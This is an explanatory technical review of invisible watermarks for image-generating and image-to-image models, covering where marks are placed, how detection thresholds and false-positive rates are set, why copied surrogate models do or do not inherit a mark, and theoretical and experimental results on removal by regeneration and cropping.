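# Do image-model watermarks survive copying, reuse and image-to-image transformation?

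## What is watermarked, what can happen to it, and how detection is decided

An invisible watermark is a signal in an image that a program can read but viewers do not notice. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (Fernandez, 2025) dates digital watermarking to the early 1990s and links its recent revival to generative models. Companies that run these models want to recognise their own output later, and sometimes a copy of the model itself. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act also obliges providers to mark synthetic images in machine-readable form. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) reports that a later law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed this duty to 2 December 2026 for systems placed on the market before 2 August 2026.

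In every scheme, an embedder (a network or rule) writes the watermark and an extractor reads it. A multi-bit watermark carries a message, such as a user's ID number. A zero-bit watermark has no message, so the extractor detects only whether it is present. Most schemes have an embedding strength, a setting that scales how much the watermark changes the image or the noise from which the image is generated. A stronger watermark usually survives more damage but is easier to see.

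### Models that take an image and return an image

An image-to-image model takes one picture and returns another. A rain-removal model, for example, takes a photograph of a street in the rain and returns the same street without the rain streaks. Developers can train it on clean photographs with artificial rain drawn over them, as An, Hua and colleagues (2025) did in *Decoder Gradient Shield*. Rain removal is a restoration task, in which the output stays close to the input pixel by pixel.

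Style transfer keeps the scene and changes how it looks. In *Good Artists Copy, Great Artists Steal*, Szyller, Duddu and colleagues (2021) studied one model that turns selfies into anime portraits and another that turns photographs into imitation Monets. They also studied super-resolution, which enlarges a small picture and must add detail the original lacks. One of their examples enlarges a 175 by 100 pixel image fourfold.

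In inpainting, the user masks part of an image, such as a parked car, and the model repaints only that part. In regeneration, a program encodes the image, usually adds noise, and has a generative model rebuild it with the same visible content. In *Robust Watermarking Using Generative Priors Against Image Editing*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) distinguish random regeneration from deterministic regeneration, in which the program computes the noise from which the model would recreate the image.

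Image-to-image models can therefore be the source of watermarked images or a way of altering them. For example, a company may want to watermark the output of its rain-removal model, and a stranger may run someone else's watermarked picture through a style-transfer model.

### Marking an image and marking a model

Owners check watermarks in images to learn where a picture came from, and watermarks in models to learn whether someone else's model derives from theirs. An and colleagues group the ways of checking a model by the access each method needs.

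White-box verification requires access to the suspect model's internals, because the owner has written the mark into the weights or other internal values. Trigger-based verification, which many papers call black-box, requires only the ability to query the model. The owner has trained her model to respond oddly to a few secret inputs, and she tries those inputs on the suspect model. The odd response is a wrong label if the model is a classifier, but it has to be a picture if the model is image-to-image. The survey *Identifying Appropriate Intellectual Property Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* (2023) describes how Quan and colleagues did this for image-to-image models. They used noise or out-of-place pictures as triggers, made a "verification image" for each with a simple filter, and fine-tuned the model on these pairs together with its ordinary data.

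In box-free verification, the owner reads the mark from ordinary output images, without needing the model's weights or special inputs. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Model Intellectual Property Protection via Deep Watermarking*, argued for this approach in image-processing models because an owner who suspects piracy can see only the suspect model's outputs unless she sues. They placed an embedder directly after the protected model, so that customers received only marked images. The hidden mark could be a whole logo. They trained the extractor to return that logo from marked images and a blank image from clean ones, because an extractor that also found the logo in clean images would be useless as evidence.

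A box-free watermark is an image watermark that the owner also uses as evidence about a model. The same faint pattern may serve both purposes, but the requirements for each differ.

### Where the mark sits

*ClusterMark* (2025) lists four places to put a mark in a generated image. The simplest is the finished pixels. An embedder network computes a faint pattern from the picture and a message, multiplies it by the embedding strength and adds it to the picture. During training, the developers compress, crop or brighten the marked pictures before passing them to the extractor network, so that the two networks learn a pattern that survives these changes. This method works on any image, including a photograph.

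A watermark can also be built into the decoder weights. A latent diffusion model, such as Stable Diffusion, generates an image in compressed form, which a decoder then turns into pixels. Stable Signature fine-tunes that decoder so that every image it produces carries the same message.

A third place to put a watermark is the random noise that a diffusion model starts from and removes step by step. Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading, for example, put a pattern or a coded message into this noise. To read it, the extractor runs the process backwards from the finished image to estimate the starting noise, then looks for the pattern or message there. The mark influences the picture's composition from the start rather than being a separate layer on top.

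Autoregressive image models generate a picture as a sequence of tokens, each an entry in a fixed codebook of visual fragments, and a decoder turns the sequence into pixels. *Watermarking Autoregressive Image Generation* (Jovanović, Labiad and colleagues, 2025) adapts a language-model watermark to these models. A secret key divides the codebook into "green" and "red" tokens, and the generator favours green ones. The extractor converts the picture back to tokens and counts the green ones. If the count is high, it computes a p-value, the probability that an unmarked image would have a count at least as high.

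The weak point is converting the image back to tokens. For one model, Jovanović and colleagues recovered only 66% of the original tokens from untouched images, 31% after heavy JPEG compression and 1% after a mirror flip. Text hardly has this problem, and with a Llama language model 99.5% of the tokens matched. A two-thirds match can still be enough for detection, and one of their example images gave a p-value of one in a billion after the conversion. They also retrained the tokeniser and added a second signal for undoing flips and crops.

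Where a watermark is placed limits who can use it. A conventional rain-removal network draws no starting noise and samples no tokens, so its owner has to mark the pixels or the weights. Real photographs also have no starting noise, so Lu and colleagues computed one for each photograph and marked that when they tested three starting-noise methods. The resulting pictures were visibly changed. Fernandez points out that a mark in the weights stays with a published model, whereas anyone who runs the model themselves can leave out a mark that depends on the sampling procedure.

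### Three routes to failure

A watermark can fail when someone transforms an output image, copies the model from its outputs, or reuses the model's weights or outputs. Experiments on one of these are weak evidence about the others.

Transformation alters a single picture by compressing, restyling or enlarging it, repainting a corner, or regenerating the whole image. Detection then depends on whether the extractor can find what is left of the original signal, not on whether a model has learned the watermark.

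Copying is harder for a watermark to survive. The copier sends many images to the owner's model, saves each input with its output, and trains a surrogate model on the pairs, without needing the original's weights or design. Box-free verification then works only if the surrogate has learned the watermark as part of the task and adds it to new images that the owner's embedder never touched. Trigger-based marks are poorly suited to this because a copier who never sends a trigger never records the odd response. Zhang and colleagues expected them to fail against copying.

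Reuse covers two practices. In the first, someone fine-tunes the watermarked model's weights, and the question is whether the altered weights still produce the watermark. In the second, someone trains a different model on watermarked pictures. If that model's pictures then carry a detectable watermark, the watermark is called radioactive. *Radioactive Watermarks in Diffusion and Autoregressive Image Generative Models* (2025) is about this property. Reusing outputs differs from copying, where the second party has input-output pairs and wants to reproduce the same function. Someone who reuses outputs may have only the pictures and want a generator of their own.

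Whether a mark is present, and how strong it is, depends on the route. For example, a pattern in the starting noise may survive an edit, but someone who has the model's weights can use ordinary noise instead and generate images that never had a mark.

### Scores and thresholds

Verification means deciding from a score and a threshold whether an image or a model carries the owner's watermark. When the mark is a logo, the usual score is normalised correlation. Write the extracted logo and the true one as two long lists of pixel values, a and b; then

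NC(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

the sum of the pixelwise products divided by the lengths of the two lists. It equals 1 when the logos agree up to overall brightness. An and colleagues count the mark as present above 0.96. That looks severe, but it does not correspond to any particular error rate until someone measures how often unmarked images exceed it. High values can also come cheaply. With white as 1 and black as 0, a logo that is nine-tenths white has a correlation of about 0.95 with an empty white square.

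When the mark is a message, the score is bit accuracy, the share of message bits that the extractor reads correctly. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average. For any score, the true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of watermarked images that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of unmarked images that it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both. Fernandez describes large platforms as handling billions of uploads a day. At that scale, an FPR of one in a thousand would mean millions of false alarms daily.

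A detection threshold can be derived from how many bits would match by chance. Suppose the message has 256 bits and each bit read from an unmarked image has an independent one-half chance of matching the owner's message. The number of matches then has a mean of 256 × 0.5 = 128 and a standard deviation of √(256 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 8. A threshold of at least 147 matches is 19 above the mean, or nearly two and a half standard deviations, and an unmarked image would reach it about 1% of the time. *Latent Watermarks Under Generative Editing* (Lee and Cho, 2026) uses this rule for one of its methods and gives the probability as 1.0285%.

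A threshold of 147 matching bits out of 256 is a bit accuracy of 57%, so an image can lose more than four bits in ten and still count as detected. For an FPR of one in a million, the same message needs about 167 matches, or 65%. Shorter messages need a higher bit accuracy to reach the same FPR. For an FPR of one in ten thousand, *VideoMarkBench* (2025) requires 67 matches out of 96, or 70%, but 27 out of 32, or 84%. With 16 bits, no threshold can reach one in a million, because even a perfect match happens by chance about once in 65,000 tries. A bit accuracy of 75% can therefore be well above the threshold for one method and below it for another.

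Treating the extracted bits as fair coin flips is an assumption. If the owner picks her message at random, each bit extracted from an unmarked image has a one-half probability of matching it, whatever the extractor returns, but only on average over all the messages she might have picked. Once the message is fixed, an extractor that tends to return certain bits may match it too often, and Jovanović and colleagues warn that the bits from neural extractors can be biased or correlated. The alternative is to set the threshold from real unmarked images, but the FPR on other images can then differ from the target. Lee and Cho used 100 images to set thresholds for seven methods at a nominal FPR of 1%, then tested them on 500 others. The realised rates ranged from 0.8% to 3.4%.

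TPR has a further limitation: once every marked image passes, it cannot rise, and two methods at 100% may have very different room to spare. Score separation, written d', measures that room. It is the distance between the mean scores of marked and unmarked images, in units of their pooled standard deviation:

d' = (m₁ − m₀) / √((s₁² + s₀²) / 2),

where m₁ and s₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for marked images, and m₀ and s₀ those for unmarked ones. Take the 256-bit message again, and suppose that each bit of a marked image comes out right with probability 0.75, independently of the rest. The marked images average 192 matches with a standard deviation of about 6.9, so d' is 64 / 7.5, or roughly 8.6. For bell-shaped scores of equal spread, a d' of 2.3 would let only half the marked images past a 1% threshold, while a d' of 5 would let through more than 99%.

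### Bit accuracy, detection and ownership

Papers on watermarking do not always distinguish between a high average bit accuracy, a detection and a proof of ownership.

The average bit accuracy of a set of marked images does not determine how many of them a detector would flag. An average of 0.75 on the 256-bit message could mean that every image has about three-quarters of its bits right, in which case practically all of them pass the 147-match rule. It could also mean that half the images are perfect and the other half match only by chance, in which case only about half pass. Detection depends just as much on how many bits match in unmarked images. Lu and colleagues compare two hypothetical 100-bit watermarks, and the one with higher bit accuracy is detected less reliably at the same FPR. The first reads 80% of bits correctly from marked images and matches 50% on unmarked ones. At a threshold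 of 70, it has a TPR of 0.99 and an FPR of 1.6 in 100,000. The second reads 90% correctly but matches 70% on unmarked images, so it needs a threshold of 87 to reach the same FPR, and its TPR drops to 0.8.

The reliability of a watermark detection depends on the false-positive rate of the rule used to decide it. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested TrustMark, a widely available pixel watermark with an error-correcting code. Its detector reports a watermark whenever the bits form a valid codeword, and it did so on 5.9% to 15.3% of unmarked images, depending on the variant. They recommend checking instead whether the bits match the particular message the verifier expects. They also note that their 85 unmarked images, even with no false positives, would show only that the false-positive rate is below about 4%. To show with 95% confidence that it is below one in a thousand, they would need 3,688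 independent images with no false positives.

Proving ownership requires more than detecting a watermark, because someone else could have put it there. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats unforgeability as a separate property, meaning that nobody without the secret key should be able to make an image that passes verification. A robust watermark can still be forged if an attacker can copy it from one image to another, and the forged mark will be just as robust. The paper also distinguishes watermarks that identify the provider's model from those that identify the user who made the image. A provider's watermark alone does not establish which customer owns an image.

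To show that a model was copied, the owner must also show that the suspect model's outputs carry her mark because it was trained on her model's outputs. She can pool results from many images. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a hundred outputs from an innocent model should produce about one false alarm, so thirty detections would be strong evidence even though the detector missed seventy. This calculation holds only if false alarms on that model's outputs are independent and occur at a rate of 1%, and a threshold set on ordinary photographs guarantees neither. Lee and Cho measured false-positive rates on unmarked source images, with and without distortions such as compression, but not on unmarked images that an editing model had altered. An owner who accuses a rain-removal model of being a copy would want the false-positive rate on outputs of other rain-removal models trained without her data.

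## What theory predicts about copying and regeneration

A surrogate learns a watermark because doing so lowers its training loss, just as learning its task does. Zhang and colleagues based their box-free watermark on this argument. The owner's model M turns an input a into an output b = M(a), and an embedder adds the same faint pattern δ to every output. The copier trains her surrogate S on pairs of a and b + δ, bringing S(a) as close as she can to b + δ. At least one perfect solution exists, S = M + δ, which performs the task and then adds the pattern. A surrogate that performs the task equally well but leaves out δ has a higher loss.

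### What a copy keeps and what it averages away

The argument becomes exact under squared loss, the sum of squared pixel differences. Let Y be the target that the training data give for an input a. Y may vary for the same a, for instance if the embedder makes random choices. The expected loss of an output s is then

E[(s − Y)² | a] = Var(Y | a) + (s − E[Y | a])².

The surrogate cannot change the variance, but it brings the rest of the error to zero by outputting E[Y | a], the average target for that input. With Y = b + δ, this average is b + E[δ | a]. The best surrogate therefore keeps the part of the watermark that is predictable from the input and averages out the remainder.

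Take a single pixel whose correct value is 100, on the usual scale from 0 to 255. If the embedder always adds 2, every target is 102. A surrogate that outputs 100 has a squared error of 4, and one that outputs 102 has none. If the embedder instead adds or subtracts 2 at random with equal probability, an output of 102 is correct half the time and off by 4 the other half, for an average squared error of 8. An output of 100 is always off by 2, which gives an average of 4, and no other output does better. The watermark is as strong in each training image as before, but the surrogate learns none of it. If the embedder adds 2 three times out of four and subtracts 2 otherwise, the best output is 101, and the surrogate reproduces the pattern at half strength.

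A surrogate can learn a pattern that varies from image to image, as long as the pattern is predictable from the input. Zhang and colleagues' embedding network adapts its changes to each picture, and the logo isn't visible in those changes even when they are magnified tenfold. But if neither the model nor the embedder makes random choices, the changes are still a function of the input, and a good enough surrogate could learn them in full. An owner who writes a new random message into every output is worse off, because a copier's surrogate can learn only what the patterns for different messages have in common.

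Zhang and colleagues write that loss minimisation "theoretically guarantees" that a good surrogate learns the pattern. This holds only if the surrogate gets close to the minimum loss. In one of their rain-removal tests, the marked and unmarked images typically differed by 2 grey levels out of 255, while the rain-removal model's own errors were about 6. If a surrogate with errors of that size missed the watermark entirely, its squared loss would rise by only about 13%. The surrogate's capacity also matters. When they shrank a simple surrogate that removes ribs from chest X-rays, it became a worse copy and the logo almost disappeared from its outputs.

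The loss argument explains why a surrogate learns to reproduce δ, but it doesn't guarantee that the extractor can read the result. The surrogate reproduces δ with distortions, and an extractor trained only on the embedder's own output mostly fails to detect it. Zhang and colleagues had to train a surrogate themselves and fine-tune the extractor on its outputs.

### Why crops break a fixed pattern

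Developers routinely crop, rotate and resize their training images at random, because a model trained on varied images generalises better. A copier who does this applies the same change to the input and the output, so each pair still matches. *Exploring Structure Consistency for Deep Model Watermarking* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up by the same group, explains why this step defeats a fixed pattern. If T is the random change, the surrogate receives T(a) and has to produce T(b + δ), which for a linear change equals T(b) + T(δ). Producing T(b) from T(a) is the task the surrogate is trained to do. But T(δ) depends on where the crop began or how far the image turned, and the cropped input reveals little about either.

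If δ consists of vertical stripes one pixel wide, alternately +2 and −2, moving the crop by one column reverses every sign. About half of all random crops begin on an even column and half on an odd one, so each pixel of the cropped image is about equally likely to get +2 or −2, like the coin-toss pixel above, and the best surrogate outputs no stripes. A coarser pattern would lose less if the crops moved by only a few pixels, because neighbouring crops would still agree on most signs.

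The group tried repeating a logo across the image but recovered nothing, because cropping still shifts the copies and rotation still turns them. A uniform tint would survive, since every crop of it is the same, but it would be poor evidence because the extractor could learn to return the tint for every image, marked or not.

Their solution was to attach the watermark to the picture's outlines, which move with the picture when a copier crops or rotates it. A standard edge-finding algorithm marks the outlines in the output image, and the embedder hides a map in which they have a colour set by the owner's message and everything else is white. The surrogate can detect or predict the outlines from its input, so E[T(δ) | T(a)] no longer averages to zero. In the group's rain-removal tests, random cropping, rotation and resizing removed the fixed logo from every surrogate, but a fine-tuned extractor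 could still read the edge colour from most of the outputs.

The drawback is that the message is short, because three channels with colour values 20 levels apart give only roughly 2,000 colours, or about 11 bits. The group counts an extraction as successful if no channel is off by more than 10 levels, a condition that a random colour would meet about once in 1,800 tries. They observed no false positives, because the extractor had learned to return white for unmarked images. However, the false-positive rate of this learned behaviour cannot be calculated as it can for a long message.

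A copier can also dilute the watermark by adding unmarked training pairs from other sources. If half of the pairs are unmarked and nothing in the inputs distinguishes them, the surrogate should reproduce the pattern at half strength, according to the squared-loss argument. The pattern may still be detectable at that strength. Zhang and colleagues could read the edge colour in about two-thirds of the outputs of a surrogate trained on such a mixture.

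### Surrogates trained with other losses

A surrogate trained with squared loss outputs the average target. One trained with absolute loss, which adds up the sizes of the errors without squaring them, outputs the median instead. For the pixel that receives +2 three times out of four, the median target is 102, so the surrogate would inherit the pattern at full strength rather than half. For a constant δ, both losses give the same result.

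Perceptual and adversarial losses weaken the argument further, although what follows is inferred from their form. A perceptual loss compares images after a pretrained recognition network has converted them into features. Omitting a faint watermark δ adds about ‖Jδ‖² to the loss instead of ‖δ‖², where J describes how the features respond to small pixel changes. If the features hardly respond to δ, training hardly rewards the model for reproducing it.

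An adversarial loss comes from a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell the surrogate's outputs from the owner's. This could help or hurt the watermark. All of the owner's outputs carry the mark, so a discriminator that detects it will penalise outputs without it, while one that doesn't will not push the surrogate to reproduce it. The averaging rule also no longer holds. An image halfway between two watermark patterns may have the lowest squared error, but it resembles none of the owner's outputs, so a discriminator may reject it.

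The evidence is consistent with the concern about perceptual loss but doesn't settle it. In rain removal without random cropping, Zhang and colleagues read the fixed logo from 86% of a surrogate's outputs and the edge colour from 59% when the surrogate was trained with perceptual loss alone. Both figures were 100% with every other loss they tried, including perceptual and adversarial loss together. But their earlier paper had left out perceptual loss alone because it produced such poor copies, and a poor copy may lose the watermark whatever the loss.

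Developers choose losses to suit the task. Rain removal has one correct answer for each pixel, so a pixel loss makes sense. Style transfer and fine detail in super-resolution have many acceptable answers, which a pixel loss would blur together. The theory therefore gives a stronger reason to expect watermarks to carry over to copied restoration models than to copied style-transfer models.

### A limit on detection after regeneration

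In copying, a surrogate can learn one pattern from thousands of images, whereas a detector checking a regenerated picture has only one damaged image. *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives a theorem for regeneration attacks that add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the encoded picture, then rebuild the picture with an ordinary denoiser or a diffusion model.

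Let Δ be the size of the watermark, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel differences between the marked and unmarked picture. If the attacker adds the noise directly to the pixels, every detector with a false-positive rate of α satisfies

TPR ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + Δ/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If she adds the noise in a latent space, LΔ takes the place of Δ. The Lipschitz factor L bounds how much the encoder stretches the difference between the two pictures: a factor of 0.1 means that the encodings are at most a tenth as far apart as the images. The paper states the result as a lower limit on missed detections, which is equivalent.

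The proof compares two clouds of noise, one centred on the encoding of the unmarked picture and the other on that of the marked picture. Both have spread σ in every direction, so only the line joining their centres helps to tell them apart. Along that line the centres are at most LΔ/σ standard deviations apart. The best possible test for two such bell curves has the TPR in the formula, and nothing done to the noisy encoding afterwards can improve on it, because rebuilding the picture adds no information about which cloud it came from. (The appendix divides by σ² at this point, but σ, as in the theorem itself, is correct.)

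No detector's score separation d' can therefore exceed the ratio LΔ/σ. At a 1% false-positive rate, this limits the TPR to about 9% when the ratio is 1, 37% when it is 2, and 75% when it is 3. The limit applies even to a detector that has the secret key or the original picture for comparison.

This takes a lot of noise, because Δ adds up over the whole image while σ describes the noise on a single value. For example, a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values. If they range from 0 to 1 and a watermark typically changes each one by 0.01, Δ is 0.01 × √786,432, or about 8.9. To bring the ratio down to 1, an attacker working on the pixels would have to add noise with a standard deviation almost nine times the range from black to white.

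An encoder can make removal easier by discarding much of the watermark before noise is added. Rounding pixel values, for example, can erase a watermark hidden in their last digits, which makes L zero. Zhao and colleagues found that neural encoders also shrank the existing watermarks they examined. Even so, the 9% limit holds only if the marked and unmarked encodings are very close. Stable Diffusion encodes a 512 by 512 image as 16,384 numbers, and at their strongest diffusion setting, with a σ of 0.57, a typical number could differ by at most 0.0045 between the two encodings. L also depends on the image and the watermark, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a carefully designed watermark could exploit an encoder's weak points to make L much larger than 1.

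Regeneration can remove a watermark in practice even at noise levels where the theorem does not guarantee removal. The theorem limits the best possible detector, but real extractors work without the original picture and have not been trained on this kind of damage. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, a real detector performed below that limit.

The formula also predicts that stronger watermarks take proportionally more noise to remove. StegaStamp, a watermark designed to survive printing and photographing, changed the pictures in these tests about four times as much as RivaGAN, a fainter pixel watermark. If the encoder shrinks both changes equally, the same guarantee requires about four times as much noise for StegaStamp. This agrees with the paper's finding that only diffusion with heavy noise removed StegaStamp.

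A companion theorem on the quality of the rebuilt picture states that if the rebuilding step can restore a noisy unmarked picture to within some distance of the original, it can do the same for the marked one, with a higher chance of failure. When σ equals LΔ, a failure rate of 0.01% on unmarked pictures becomes at most about 2.7% on marked ones. The theorem assumes that rebuilding works at the chosen noise level, so "provably removable" means removable without visible loss only when a model can restore the picture from that much noise.

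Several nearby cases fall outside the guarantee:

- An autoencoder attack compresses and rebuilds the picture with noise whose size depends on the input. The size of the noise could itself reveal the watermark, so the theorem does not strictly apply, although the attack worked well in the paper's experiments.
- Deterministic regeneration adds no random noise. With σ at zero, the formula allows a TPR of 100%.
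- A set of images gives a detector more to work with. If n regenerated pictures carry equally strong watermarks and have independent noise, the ratio grows to √n × LΔ/σ. Twenty-five pictures with a ratio of 1 have a combined ratio of 5, and the limit rises from 9% to more than 99%.

### Watermarks in the content or layout

The theorem depends on the marked and unmarked pictures being close, pixel by pixel. Starting-noise watermarks such as Tree-Ring do not meet this condition. The same prompt may produce an astronaut on a horse with and without the watermark, but the horse's pose and the shapes of the rocks behind it differ. If the two pictures typically differ by 0.3 per value on a scale from 0 to 1, Δ is about 266, thirty times as large as in the earlier example. If the encoder treated both cases alike, an attacker would need thirty times as much noise for the same guarantee, which would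 leave little of the scene.

Another, more direct reason to expect such a watermark to last is that regeneration aims to preserve the visible content, which Tree-Ring's mark has helped to shape. A model that rebuilds the scene faithfully may also rebuild much of the evidence of the watermark. Zhao and colleagues could still detect Tree-Ring in nearly every image after regeneration. Their theorem allows a TPR of 100% but does not prove that Tree-Ring must survive. An edit that rearranges the scene could damage the watermark, and so could an attack on the starting noise.

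### Information-theoretic claims about diffusion editing

Several preprints from 2025 and 2026 argue that diffusion editing erases watermarks almost inevitably. Their main tool is mutual information, the number of bits an observer can learn about the hidden message from the edited image. Further processing cannot increase this number, so no later step can restore what the noise added during editing has destroyed.

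Two papers argue informally that regeneration removes watermarks. *Vanishing Watermarks* (2026) describes diffusion as an information filter that keeps the content and treats the watermark as noise. *Diffusion-Based Image Editing for Breaking Robust Watermarks* (2025) points out that a fully regenerated image is like a fresh draw from the model, with no trace of the old message. This holds for full regeneration, but an editor who wants to keep the picture can regenerate it only partially.

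Ni, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Information-Theoretic Fragility of Robust Watermarking under Diffusion Editing*, prove a version of the same statement. As the share of the original signal in the noisy encoding falls to zero, so does the mutual information between the encoding and the message. But in that limit, the encoding also contains nothing about the picture. They add that the mutual information becomes very small at moderate noise levels, but the theorem does not show how small.

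Two later preprints give explicit bounds. Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Editing Away the Evidence*, limit the mutual information to

(d/2) log(1 + γ²ᾱ / (1 − ᾱ)),

where d is the number of pixel values, γ is the watermark's strength per value, and ᾱ is the share of the signal's power that is left after noising. They argue that γ is small and the logarithm therefore close to zero, but d/2 multiplies it. For a 512 by 512 colour image with γ = 0.02 and ᾱ = 0.5, the logarithm is 0.0004 and the bound is still about 227 bits. The message in their proposed tests has 96, so at this noise level the bound rules out nothing.

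The bound in *When Denoising Becomes Unsigning* (Gu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem. It is proportional to the squared distance between differently marked versions of an image, summed over the whole image, so a change too faint to see can still add up to a large total.

Both papers then use Fano's inequality to derive a minimum error rate for reading the whole message when mutual information is low. Detecting the watermark requires much less information. Suppose an extractor reads each bit of a 256-bit message correctly with probability 0.574, independently of the others. Its output contains only about 4 bits of information about the message, so by Fano's inequality, it would fail to recover the full message at least 98% of the time. Yet about half of the watermarked images would still match at least 147 bits, the detection threshold for a 1% false-positive rate.

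The bounds also assume that everything in the edited image has passed through the noise, which is not true of many editors. An inpainting tool may copy the unmasked pixels from the source, and Ni and colleagues suggest giving the model the watermarked image as a faint reference while it rebuilds the picture. In both cases, the watermark can reach the edited image without passing through the noise.

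In a separate argument, Qi and colleagues assume, without deriving it, that denoising shrinks any difference between a marked and an unmarked input by a fixed factor. But shrinking a signal does not by itself destroy the information in it.

The tables in these two papers contain hypothetical values, so they are not evidence. Gu and colleagues give bit accuracies to a tenth of a percentage point for four watermarks under several editors, but state that all the numerical results are hypothetical, which "follows the instruction to include hypothetical tables". Qi and colleagues likewise say that every table uses hypothetical values. They chose these values to match trends in earlier publications, so the agreement does not confirm those trends. Their abstract does not mention this and describes the results as an evaluation, so someone who read only the abstract would mistake invented figures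 for measurements.

Emily Davis and Finn Carter co-wrote both papers and the one by Ni and colleagues, which presents its experiments as real. Its figures need independent replication before anyone relies on them.

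## Experiments on copying restoration models

Much of the evidence that a watermark can survive copying comes from one framework, which its designers tested mainly on restoration tasks. Zhang, Chen and colleagues introduced it in *Model Watermarking for Image Processing Networks* (2020) for models that remove rain from photographs and models that remove ribs from chest X-rays. They published an extended version in 2021, and their work on structure consistency builds on the same design.

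The framework hides the owner's logo in every output and trains a network to find it. It developed from the idea of stamping a visible logo on every output, so that a surrogate trained on those outputs would draw the logo too. But a visible logo spoils the pictures for paying customers, and someone copying the model can paint it out before training.

### How the framework works

The embedder that follows the owner's model is a U-Net, a network that shrinks an image and then enlarges it, with direct links carrying fine detail from the first half to the second. Three losses keep the marked image close to the unmarked one: the squared pixel difference, a perceptual loss, and an adversarial loss from a discriminator trained to tell the two apart. In the 2020 tests, marked and unmarked images typically differed by about 2.6 grey levels out of 255 for rain removal and by 1 level for the X-rays.

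The extractor trains alongside the embedder. Write R(x) for the picture it returns from an image x, W for the logo and W₀ for a blank picture. For an input a, an unmarked output b and a marked output b′, the extractor's loss is

‖R(b′) − W‖² + ‖R(a) − W₀‖² + ‖R(b) − W₀‖² + ‖R(x) − R(y)‖²,

where x and y are any two marked images. The first term covers marked images, and the two terms with W₀, the clean loss, cover unmarked ones. When Zhang and colleagues left out the clean loss, the extractor found the logo in unmarked images as well. The last term, the consistency loss, penalises differences between the pictures extracted from different marked images. Without it, the extractor recovered only a faint logo from surrogates' outputs, or none at all.

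After this first stage, the extractor recovers the logo almost perfectly from the outputs of the owner's model, but mostly fails on a surrogate's. In the second stage, the owner therefore trains a surrogate herself, by default a U-Net with squared loss, on her model's inputs and marked outputs. She then adds this surrogate's outputs to the extractor's training images, with the logo as the correct answer, and fine-tunes the extractor. She leaves the embedder unchanged.

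A sharp extracted logo can make it seem that the image carried more information than it did. An extractor that has learned only one logo can store it in its own weights, so it needs only a yes-or-no signal from the image. Even a logo of thousands of pixels is then a zero-bit watermark.

### Results for rain and rib removal

For rain removal, the group added artificial rain to 12,100 photographs from PASCAL VOC, a public image collection. They used 6,000 to train the embedder and extractor, another 6,000 to train surrogates and 100 for testing. The X-ray experiment used half as many training images and also 100 test images. The group counted an extraction as successful if its normalised correlation with the true logo was above 0.95.

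The group didn't have enough computing power to test every combination of architecture and loss. They trained four architectures with squared loss: a plain stack of convolutional layers, an autoencoder with 9 residual blocks, another with 16, and a U-Net. They then trained the U-Net with five other losses, for a total of nine surrogates per task. The table gives the 2020 paper's results, as the share of each surrogate's outputs from which the extractor recovered the logo.

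| Surrogate and loss | Ribs, both stages | Ribs, first stage only | Rain, both stages | Rain, first stage only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain convolutional, squared | 92% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 9 residual blocks, squared | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 16 residual blocks, squared | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| U-Net, squared | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| U-Net, absolute | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| U-Net, absolute + adversarial | 100% | 98% | 100% | 0% |
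| U-Net, squared + adversarial | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| U-Net, perceptual | 88% | 0% | 86% | 24% |
| U-Net, perceptual + adversarial | 92% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The second stage changes only the extractor, so the signal a surrogate carries stays the same. Most of the surrogates that score 0% with the first-stage extractor score 100% with the fine-tuned one, so they had learned a signal that the first-stage extractor could not detect. Three of the four exceptions combined a pixel loss with an adversarial loss. Adversarial training tends to give sharper images, which may be closer to those the extractor had already seen.

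Small differences in the table mean little. A score of 100% on 100 images is compatible with a true rate of about 97%, and the figures also changed between publications. For rib removal with perceptual and adversarial loss, the rate measured by correlation was 92% in the 2020 version and 71% in the 2021 version. In the same setting, a classifier accepted 94% of the extracted pictures. Many of the logos that failed the correlation test were evidently damaged but still recognisable, so the rate depends on the decision rule as well as on the surrogate.

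The group also compared their method with older watermarks that use fixed rules instead of trained networks. One encodes 64 bits as a pattern spread across the pixels. Its extractor recovered the message from every output of the U-Net surrogate in both tasks, but from none of the other three architectures' outputs. Older methods that hide the message in an image's frequency components failed completely.

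### What the fine-tuned extractor recognises

Fine-tuning the extractor on a surrogate raises a doubt about these results. In the second stage, the extractor learns to return the logo for a surrogate's outputs and a blank for rainy inputs and clean targets. The training data includes no outputs from a surrogate trained without the watermark, so the extractor could learn to recognise the slight blur that such networks leave instead of the watermark. It would then also find the owner's logo in the output of a competitor's model that was not copied from the owner's.

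Several results count against this explanation, although none tests it directly. The 64-bit method found the message in the U-Net's outputs even though it had no trained extractor that could have learned such a shortcut. In the 2021 paper, the group varied the number of channels, or feature maps, in the layers of a weak rib-removal surrogate. Extraction rose from 3% with 8 channels to 99% with 256. An extractor that reacted only to blur should also have reacted to the 8-channel network, because that was the poorer copy.

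Shrinking a surrogate is therefore a costly way to lose the mark. A copier has better options, and cropping is the simplest.

### When the copier crops and rotates

All the rates above assume that the copier trains on the images exactly as she received them. In their structure-consistency experiments, Zhang and colleagues had the copier apply the usual random changes to the images, including rotation by up to 30 degrees either way, crops of 224 by 224 pixels and resizing to 128. To make the copier's data less like the owner's, they also trained the owner's model on PASCAL VOC photographs and the copier's on 5,000 photographs from COCO. The tests used another 1,000 images.

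With these changes, even the fine-tuned extractor did not find the fixed logo in any output from the nine rain-removal surrogates. This is the best evidence that the second stage does not simply teach the extractor to recognise copies, because these surrogates were the same kinds of network, trained on the same task.

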